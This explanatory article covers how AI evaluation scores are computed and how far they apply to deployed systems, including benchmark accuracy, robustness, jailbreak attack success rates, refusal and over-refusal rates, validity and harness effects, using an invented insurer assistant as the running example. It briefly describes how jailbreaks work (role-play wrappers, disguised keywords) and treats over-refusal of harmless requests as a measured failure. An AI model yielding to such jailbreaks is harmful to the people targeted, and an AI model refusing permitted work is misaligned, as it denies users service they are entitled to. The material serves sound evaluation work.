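# Model-level AI evaluation scores: what accuracy, robustness, jailbreak-resistance and refusal rates measure, and what they say about deployed systems

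## Models, deployed systems and the four kinds of score

A model-level evaluation score is a number that summarises how a trained AI model performed on a set of test tasks, apart from any product that contains it. Developers publish such scores when they release a large language model (a network trained on text to produce more text), and outside testers add their own. Four common kinds are benchmark accuracy, robustness, jailbreak resistance and refusal rates. A company that wants to use a model in a product often has only these scores at first, and must judge from them how the product would behave once built.

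### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The system is the deployed product, which consists of the model and its system prompt, retrieval, tools, memory, safeguards and interface. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) likens the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it.

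Every worked example uses the same invented deployment, with invented figures. An insurer runs an assistant that answers members' questions, looks up their policies and files their claims. The assistant handles one million requests a day, so a fault that affects one request in a thousand affects 1,000 requests daily.

The insurer buys the model and adds the rest of the system. The insurer writes the system prompt, which the software places before every conversation. It sets the tone and the permitted topics, so a model that discusses investments freely elsewhere may refuse to discuss them here. Retrieval is a search step that finds passages in the insurer's policy documents and adds them to the model's input. It can supply facts that were absent from the training data, but the passages may come from an outdated policy. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*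 (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that an application may give a correct answer even after fetching irrelevant documents. A test that checks only the answer would miss that fault.

Tools are functions that the model can call, in this case a policy lookup and a claims form. They change the kinds of error that can occur. In Singapore AISI's examples of hallucination (the fabrication of false statements), a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an assistant with tools may process the wrong refund or report an action it never took. Tools can also fail on their own, by returning malformed data or no data. Memory carries over material from earlier turns or sessions, so today's reply to a member may depend on what she typed last week.

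Safeguards are filters, classifiers or monitors outside the model that block or flag inputs, outputs or actions. An input filter can remove personal details before the model receives them, and an output filter can stop a response before it reaches the member. If the model has tools, IMDA notes that the output filter may also check that a tool call is safe and valid before it runs.

The users and the screen that shows them the model's output also matter. Microsoft Research's *AI Models vs. AI Systems* describes a model (not a language model) that predicted, after three sessions of online therapy for depression or anxiety, whether a patient would improve by the end of treatment. Trained on the records of nearly 50,000 patients, it was 87% accurate. Research with the patients' coaches found that a single screen listing the predictions for all of a coach's patients could demotivate the coach,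 whereas the same prediction inside one patient's record could guide treatment. The choice of screen doesn't change the model's accuracy, and the clinical team could also shift the balance between missing patients who need help and helping patients who don't while overall accuracy stayed at 87%.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the general point as a formula:

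B = f(M, S, C)

Deployed behaviour (B) depends on the model's weights (M), which are the numbers that training fixed; on whatever surrounds the model (S), such as prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and interface; and on the context (C), meaning who uses it, for which tasks and under what oversight. In a hypothetical example, two clinical assistants have identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first response. The other must ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of M alone gives both the same score even though they behave differently. Such a test cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

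This is a thought experiment whose conclusion follows from its setup, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in any real product. They also ran a small experiment with 180 transcripts from three models. A prompt designed to help users verify answers raised one model's rating on that quality to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. So the insurer cannot assume that a system prompt that worked well with its old model will work as well with a new one.

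### Component-level and system-level evaluation

Software engineers have long tested the parts of a program one by one (unit tests) as well as the assembled program. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI, using the terms component-level and system-level evaluation. Component-level evaluation separately examines the data, the model, the guardrails or ordinary software such as the user interface. System-level evaluation examines the assembled product, including how its parts interact and how tools, guardrails and users affect what it can do. In the paper's example, a self-parking car is not safe just because its object-recognition model scores well, since the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. The paper proposes a shared vocabulary and does not measure how much results at the two levels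 differ.

Other testers use different terms for much the same thing. IMDA contrasts component testing with "output testing", which treats the whole application as a black box and checks whether its final behaviour meets expectations. Much of the testing effort so far has gone into models rather than applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives this imbalance as the reason for a pilot that matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

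A component metric is a score for one part of a system, tested apart from the rest. A tester can use the same formula to compute accuracy for the bare model or for the insurer's finished assistant, but only the first figure is a component metric. To tell whether a score in a published table is a component metric, a reader therefore needs to know exactly what the tester ran the test on, as well as the score's name.

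### The four scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a method of marking the responses. IMDA compares it to a school exam, in which the test items are the question paper, the metric is the grading scale and the grader is the teacher. In MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a well-known example, the items are multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and history, and a simple program can check whether the model's letter matches the answer key. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test items that the grader marks correct:

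accuracy = correct items ÷ all items

A model that gets 450 of 500 insurance questions right has an accuracy of 90%.

A robustness score measures how far performance holds when the tester alters the inputs in ways that should not change the answer, for instance by adding spelling mistakes or rewording the question. Testers compute it in several ways, of which a ratio is the simplest:

robustness = accuracy on altered items ÷ accuracy on original items

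If the 90% drops to 81% once the questions contain the typing errors of hurried members, the ratio is 0.9.

A jailbreak is an input that someone writes to make a model do what its developer meant it to decline, e.g. by wrapping the request in a role-play or disguising its key words. The tester draws up a list of harmful goals (for the insurer, one might be instructions for forging a medical invoice) and makes one or more attempts at each. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which the grader marks at least one permitted attempt successful:

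attack success rate = goals reached at least once ÷ all goals

Jailbreak resistance is one minus the attack success rate, so a lower attack success rate is better. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds, and it can be much higher than the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 15 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 12 goals. The attack success rate is 12%, although only 1.5% of the attempts succeeded.

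A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines:

refusal rate = refusals of harmful requests ÷ all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless requests ÷ all harmless requests

Neither is much use without the other, since a model that declined everything would reach 100% on both.

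### Six choices behind every score

Each of these percentages depends on six choices: the test items, the model version and its settings, the harness, the number of attempts, the grader, and the rule for combining the marks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the protocol settings beside them (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Without the settings, the logs may be impossible to interpret later.

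The test items decide what the score is about. Five hundred trivia questions and 500 questions from the insurer's members would yield two accuracies for one model, and the insurer has a use for only one of them. (Whether a test measures the quality in question is a matter of validity and needs its own check.)

Settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. According to the International Network, more effort generally improves performance and costs more. A developer's headline figure may therefore come from a setting that the insurer would never use, because it pays for a million requests a day. Two providers may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them has quantised it, i.e. stored its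 weights at lower precision to save computing power.

The harness is the software that feeds the model its tasks and gives it tools, memory and retries. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, gives the example of a test of what a system remembers about historical events, which no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet.

The grader can be a program, another model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows how much graders and harnesses can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so no agent could reproduce their results exactly. With these faults fixed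 and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%, a rise of 53 percentage points. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the harness and how much from the grading, and as Claude's developer it naturally prefers the higher score.

The score depends on both the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. Suppose the assistant files a certain type of claim correctly in 75% of attempts, each independent of the others, and the tester allows three. The average over attempts is 75%. If one success is enough (pass@3), the score is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three attempts must succeed (pass^3), it is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where a single success suffices and the second for agents whose users need consistency. A member who files a claim expects it to go through every time, so a score of 98%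 would greatly overstate the assistant's reliability. The one-success rule is suitable for jailbreaks because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

### Why testers use model-level scores

Model-level scores depend heavily on the tester's choices, but the insurer would still lose a lot of information by ignoring them and waiting to test the finished assistant. A tester can repeat a model-level test with the same items, settings and grader, without exposing any member to errors. Outputs vary somewhat even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers batch requests, so the repetition is not exact. It is still far closer to a controlled comparison than live traffic allows.

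The same property allows the insurer to compare models. It can put its 500 questions to five candidate models before it has built an assistant, and run them again when a new version appears. Anthropic claims that teams with tests in place can adopt a new model in days while their competitors face weeks of testing, though it offers no data. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

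Component tests also help to locate a fault. Suppose the finished assistant tells a member that her policy covers physiotherapy when it does not. The retrieval step may have fetched the wrong page, or the model may have misread the right one. A tester can paste the correct page into the model's input and ask the question again several times. If every answer is now right, retrieval is the likely cause, and a better model would probably not have helped. IMDA describes a second method, switching off one component at a time and observing how the whole application changes. Singapore AISI gives the example of a data leak, where the developer should repair the tool's safeguards, the output filter or the system prompt depending on whether the leak occurs during a tool call or in the final output.

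All this assumes that the tester has access to the model by itself, but testers often reach it through its provider's programming interface, where the provider may run its own filters. The score then measures the model and those filters together. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, and why. But it defines safeguards broadly, as any technical intervention by which developers prevent users from eliciting harmful material, and this could include the training of the model itself. A refusal rate measured through the provider's interface may combine the model's refusals with the provider's blocks, so if the insurer later runs the same model on its own machines, it may have to replace the provider's filters itself.

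## Stating the claim and checking where the test items come from

A buyer can know every setting behind a score and still conclude too much from it. Suppose a candidate model answered 450 of 500 insurance questions correctly (90%), and the insurer knows the version, the settings and the grader. The insurer should write down, in one sentence, what it wants to conclude from this score. That claim determines what further evidence it needs, including how closely the 500 questions must resemble the requests its members will send.

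### Three claims from one score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. They wrote about attack success rates, but the distinction applies to any score. A descriptive claim summarises what happened in the test, e.g. that this version of the model, with these settings, gave 450 answers that the grader marked correct. The logs are enough to verify it. An inferential claim generalises to cases outside the test, e.g. that the model would correctly answer about 90% of all the coverage questions that members ask. The 90% is an estimate. The estimand is the unknown share across all those questions, which is what the insurer wants to know. An evaluative claim adds a judgement of worth, e.g. that the model is good enough to answer members.

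The paper illustrates the difference with a hypothetical clinical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on standard care. The difference in survival among these patients is not in dispute. To say that the treatment would help other patients, the researchers must treat the participants as a sample of a wider population and test whether chance could explain the difference. To call the treatment superior, they must also justify three-year survival as the right measure, since side effects and cost may matter too.

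The insurer faces the same problem with accuracy, which counts every error equally. A wrong answer about surgery could cost a member thousands of dollars, while a wrong answer about office hours means an extra phone call. Whether 90% is acceptable therefore depends on which 50 questions the model got wrong, and adding more questions of the same kind to the test would not settle that.

A precisely defined measure can still be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a tester who counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule consistently, but it wouldn't measure safety.

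"The model handles insurance questions well" is too vague to check. A better claim is "With these settings, this version will correctly answer at least 90% of the coverage questions that members type in English." It specifies the requests, the behaviour and the threshold. Readers can also easily see what it leaves out, such as filing claims, reading uploaded letters and answering in Spanish.

### Four kinds of validity

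Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits such as personality that they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity, four of which are useful to someone choosing a model.

A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the quality it is meant to measure. A test of insurance knowledge made up of definition questions ("What is a deductible?") has poor content validity for the insurer if the insurer's members mostly ask whether their policy pays for a particular treatment.

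A test has convergent validity when its results agree with those of other tests meant to measure the same thing. Suppose two teams independently write coverage questions and put them to the insurer's five candidate models. If the models rank in nearly opposite orders on the two sets, at least one set is probably measuring something other than the ability to answer coverage questions.

A benchmark has discriminant validity if its scores don't simply track scores on tests of other qualities. If an insurance benchmark accepts answers only in a strict data format, a model that knows the policy but misplaces a bracket gets no credit, and the scores may reflect formatting skill as much as insurance knowledge. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required such structured output for at least some items. They recommend testing formatting skill separately and allowing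 retries.

Predictive validity means the scores forecast later performance. The insurer would have some evidence of it if the models with the highest test accuracy also gave the most correct answers in a pilot with real members. Inspecting the questions cannot replace such data from use.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also examined how well published benchmarks meet these standards. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. For each article, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed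 to measure, its tasks, its metric and the authors' claims.

Many benchmark authors used convenience sampling, which means they took whatever items were at hand. 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" used it in part. The review's recommendations give only 27.0% as the share that used convenience sampling, but the wording of the results implies a total of 39.3%. Just 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Convenience sampling weakens inferential claims because it gives no particular reason to expect the same accuracy on other questions.

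Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader can't tell from the analysis whether one model's two-point lead over another is more than chance. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness, which another tester might reasonably define differently.

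These percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024. It is good evidence that weak sampling was common in academic benchmarks, but the rates may be different for the benchmarks in a developer's release table today.

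The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the quality they want to measure, measure only that quality, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (the leakage of test items into training data), compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues suggest that readers can apply the same checklist to existing benchmarks, and they try it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for such problems, despite likely contamination and the lack of an error analysis. They are less comfortable when people use its scores to support broader claims about logical reasoning.

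### Estimating a capability from many benchmarks

If each benchmark is an imperfect measure, combining several might give a better one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, develops a statistical method for doing this that builds on two older approaches.

The first is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to study human cognitive abilities. It assumes that a few hidden capabilities produce all the observed scores. With one capability, the simplest version is:

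score = loading × capability + measurement error

The loading measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the capability. The other approach, from computer science, uses scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as they grow. It compresses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict how the model will do on a new task.

Kearns argues that both approaches have the same flaw. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the main "capability" that either method extracts is largely a proxy for size. A buyer comparing models on mathematical ability might therefore mostly be comparing their size, which is a failure of discriminant validity. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error in the last step.

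Kearns fitted all three to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The new model fitted better than the latent factor model on indices that reward simplicity, and it no longer had a dominant factor resembling model size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than the scaling-law approach. This is encouraging because a capability estimate is of little use if it only reproduces the scores it was fitted to.

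Still, Kearns tests the thesis's predictions against other benchmark scores, so the insurer would need separate evidence that the estimated capabilities predict how well a model handles its members' requests. Kearns also appeals to the law of large numbers, by which the errors of many separate tests should tend to cancel out. This works for independent errors, but if every mathematics benchmark drew on examinations, averaging them would not reduce the bias towards examination questions.

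### Six sources of test items

Most benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues drew their items from several sources. New handwritten items appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks, items reused from other benchmarks in 42.6%, material from human examinations or other existing sources in 38.2%, and items generated by language models in 31.2%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Reused items carry the biases of their original source, so the insurer should trace them to that source.

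Examinations are convenient because someone has already written the questions and agreed on the answers. But they contain too many self-contained problems with one right answer, and too few requests with missing or irrelevant details. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict performance on larger numbers, which language models find harder. Likewise, an examination for insurance brokers would state all the facts of a case, while a member may type only "is my knee covered?"

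Questions written by experts can be closer to real work, but they tend to reflect what experts find interesting and how they talk. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* contains 1,100 finance and law tasks that 182 professionals helped produce. The user is an expert in 74% of the finance tasks and 53% of the legal ones. That mix might suit a bank choosing a tool for its analysts, but it would under-represent the short, routine and confused questions of the insurer's members, who are mostly laypeople.

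Code repositories supply tasks that real programmers had to do. A tester can take an old bug report, restore the code to its state at the time, and check the model's repair with the project's own tests. Tasks chosen this way over-represent public, well-maintained projects and faults that an automatic test can detect, and under-represent private code, vague requests and decisions about what to build. A high score would therefore be only weak evidence that the model could maintain the insurer's claims software.

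Some testers keep an item only if current models fail it. This prevents the best models from all scoring near 100%, but it makes the score useless as an estimate of success on ordinary requests, because the tester has removed the easy items. It can also distort comparisons. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 40 questions that both get wrong. If the tester keeps only the 100 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 60% (assuming both repeat their earlier answers), although they were equally accurate on the full set. The insurer should therefore ask which models the tester used to filter the items.

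Safety testers often begin with a usage policy and write prompts for each category of prohibited content. Chouldechova and colleagues treat such a set as a stand-in for a "goal distribution", meaning the harmful goals of interest and how likely each one is. Using the same number of prompts for every category over-represents rare harms. With 50 prompts for each of ten categories, weapons get as much weight as fraud, though the insurer probably expects far more attempts at fraud. Prompts written to fit a category may also be more blatant than real ones, unless the tester has deliberately made them hard.

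Samples of real traffic come closest to the requests a product receives, and a random sample also reproduces their mix. But it represents only the people who used the product in that period, and it under-represents anyone who gave up on it or never tried it. Before launch, the insurer has no traffic. It could use transcripts from its call centre, though people may phone about different things than they would type about. A random sample can also miss rare requests. If one request in 1,000 concerns a medical emergency, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one. The insurer would have to add such cases on purpose and keep their results separate from the overall accuracy.

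### Reweighting a score to match the deployment

If a test has the right categories in the wrong proportions, simple arithmetic can correct for it. Divide the requests into categories so that each request belongs to exactly one. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the categories' shares of the deployment's traffic, and a₁, a₂ and so on the model's accuracy in each. Out of N requests, N × w₁ fall in the first category, and the model should answer N × w₁ × a₁ of them correctly. Adding up the correct answers in all the categories and dividing by N gives:

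expected accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

The expected accuracy is each category's share times its accuracy, summed over all categories. Suppose the model is right on 95% of coverage questions but 60% of claim filings.

| Category | Accuracy | Contribution in an 80/20 mix | Contribution in a 30/70 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage questions | 95% | 0.80 × 95% = 76% | 0.30 × 95% = 28.5% |
| Claim filings | 60% | 0.20 × 60% = 12% | 0.70 × 60% = 42% |
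| Expected accuracy | | 88% | 70.5% |

If the test had an 80/20 mix and the insurer's traffic has a 30/70 mix, the published figure would be 88%, but the insurer should expect 70.5%. At one million requests a day, the same model would make 295,000 errors a day instead of 120,000.

The mix can also change which model is better. A rival that scored 85% on coverage questions and 75% on claim filings would lose on the 80/20 mix, with 83% against 88%, but win on the 30/70 mix, with 78% against 70.5%. The two models tie when coverage questions make up 60% of the traffic, so to choose between them the insurer only needs to know whether its own share is above or below 60%.

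Published indices already contain weights of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, gives knowledge work and coding 25% each. Those weights are meant for a general ranking, and the insurer's members won't ask its assistant to write software. The insurer can substitute its own weights only if the publisher reports a score for each category, because it can't recover those scores from the total.

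The formula also assumes that accuracy within each category is the same in the test and in use. If the test's claim filings are all simple, the 60% accuracy on them is higher than the insurer would get in use, whatever weight the category is given. Splitting the category into simple and complicated claims would help if the test contains both.

Reweighting can't correct for a category that is entirely missing from the test, because there is no accuracy for that category to put into the formula. The insurer can only calculate the lowest and highest possible overall accuracy. Suppose 10% of requests arrive with a photographed letter, the test had no photographs, and the expected accuracy on the other 90% is 88%. Overall accuracy is then between 79.2%, if the model gets every photograph request wrong, and 89.2%, if it gets every one right. Only new test items with photographs can narrow that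 range.

### Supplying the facts and having to find them: GDPval and GDPx

Two benchmarks of professional work show how much can depend on tasks where the model must find the relevant facts itself, a category that is easy to overlook. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from real work products, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan and a customer support conversation. An expert compares the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the sectors include finance and insurance, and the occupations are the highest-earning ones in each sector that are mostly digital. GDPval therefore leans towards well-paid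 desk work.

Each of the 220 tasks in the public subset of *GDPval* comes with a prompt and any reference files, so the model receives the material it needs. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider this kind of design inadequate for today's models, which can search files and use tools over many hours. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and launched GDPx in November 2026 as a successor to GDPval, so they have an interest in finding fault with GDPval. In one GDPx finance task, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must search roughly 2,000 files for the facts, much as a junior employee would.

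SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks in 11 domains. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Scores have since risen, and on 26 November *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%.

The need to search is only one possible reason for the low scores on GDPx. Its tasks are also harder, and its finance and legal tasks give no partial credit by default, which makes long assignments difficult to pass. If a task had 84 requirements and a model had a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all of them only about 1% of the time. GDPx's percentages also cannot be compared with GDPval's, because GDPval counts how often an expert prefers the model's work to a person's.

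Two similar benchmarks help show what goes wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on AA-Briefcase, where the evidence is scattered across thousands of messages, emails and transcripts. Weaker models miss relevant files. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can only be found by combining several sources, and the best model in that report met every criterion on just 3% of tasks. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) used much smaller collections, averaging 19 files, and awarded partial credit, but the best model still met only 57.6% of the criteria. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found important evidence but failed to act on it. So models have trouble finding the right files, and may not use them properly when they do.

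GDPx also shows how a ranking depends on the claim. Safety classifiers sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and the full score counts these as failures. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report from Tamindir, notes that GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when those domains are left out. Kan and colleagues accept that either ranking is defensible. Blocked tasks should count in a claim about what a model will do for a customer, but there is reason to leave them out of a claim about how capable it is.

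The choice hardly matters for the insurer, because GDPx omits insurance by design and reweighting can't add it back. GDPval covers the sector but gives the model the source material, whereas the insurer's assistant must find the right passage in a large collection of policy documents. The insurer will therefore need its own test items, which give the model a member's incomplete question and the whole collection. Under30CEO advises companies to start with five real tasks and to give every vendor the same messy files. Five tasks may be enough to reveal a very poor product, but they can't show that a product is good, because a model that succeeds on only 55% of such tasks would still pass all five about one time in 20.

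## Judging a benchmark accuracy score

Once the insurer has settled on its claim and found a benchmark whose questions resemble its members' requests, it can check the accuracy score itself. It can ask, in order, what the tester ran, what counted as a success, whether the test items are sound, whether the model had already seen the answers, and whether the benchmark still distinguishes between good models. What the tester ran comes first because a score from a configuration the insurer will never use isn't useful to the insurer, even if the test items are sound.

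### What the tester ran

Release tables usually give little besides a model's name and its score, which can leave out a lot. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people, so it is not strictly an accuracy, though release tables list it beside accuracies.

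In September 2026 the benchmark's publisher tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and released both sets of results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a pair of scores for every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
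| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. When both harnesses run at the same effort level, the gap is smallest at max effort and largest at low effort. Changing the effort level moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level (roughly $17,000 to $23,000 in total, compared with $26,000 to $50,000).

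The harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI had studied the same two features in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,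 and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes. It also has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra are consistent with its result.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness score compares models from different companies under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its own developer designed for it. If the insurer builds its assistant on OpenAI's interface with both features on, the Provider Adapter conditions are closer to its own. If it wants a generic interface so that it can change suppliers easily, and that interface discards the model's reasoning, the Standard conditions are closer. Both scores come from puzzle games, so neither indicates how well the model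 reads an insurance policy.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% spread widely alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had printed that comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

TNW also reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered metrics. Sol's score on a hacking benchmark had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. The insurer should therefore keep a dated copy of any table it relies on and check that it can buy the settings used to produce the scores.

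A model's tools need the same scrutiny. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code and wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and one that predicted enemy patrols. ARC Prize advises readers to treat those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

Limits on time and computing also affect the score. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% with a budget of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with ten times as much. GPT-5 had exceeded the smaller budget on only 3% of problems, so chance may account for part of the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a hard limit of one million tokens per problem for the current version. The insurer would set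 a far lower limit and should expect a lower score on anything that needs long reasoning.

Even careful testers can record a setting wrongly. The GPT-5 runs for Epoch's 2025 article were meant to use high reasoning effort, but a bug, discovered later, caused every run to use medium. Reproducing a known result first can catch such mistakes. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked its coding harness by reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4. It also documented its hardware, because that can affect coding scores too. The insurer can do a smaller version of this check by running a few dozen public items with the published settings and investigating if the result is far from the published one.

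### One attempt, any of k attempts, or all of them

Once the configuration is clear, the insurer needs to know how many attempts the model had and which of them counted. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

If the attempts are independent, both of the multi-attempt measures follow from p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. At least one success is the only alternative to k failures:

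pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

All k attempts succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task on each of three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7³ = 34.3%. A publisher could honestly report 97.3%, 70% or 34.3% for the same model on the same task.

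*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k where a person can pick the best of several outputs, which assumes the person can recognise a correct one. A programmer can run three versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a member who receives three different answers about her physiotherapy cover cannot tell which is right. Pass@3 would therefore be the wrong measure for the insurer even if the assistant showed her all three answers.

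The formulas are only valid for a task with a known p. People often put a model's average accuracy into them, which can give badly wrong results because tasks differ in difficulty. Epoch's 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath show the size of the error:

| Runs | Formula with p = 29% | Measured share solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 46% |

More attempts help only on problems the model has some chance of solving. GPT-5 solved some problems repeatedly and others never. When Epoch gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, it solved none of them.

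Suppose the insurer's assistant files 70% of claims correctly on average. If every type of claim has the same 70% chance, the assistant succeeds on all three of three attempts 34.3% of the time (pass^3) and on at least one 97.3% of the time (pass@3). If 70% of claim types always succeed and the other 30% never do, both figures are 70%. Values between these extremes are also possible, so the tester has to run each task several times to find out which case applies.

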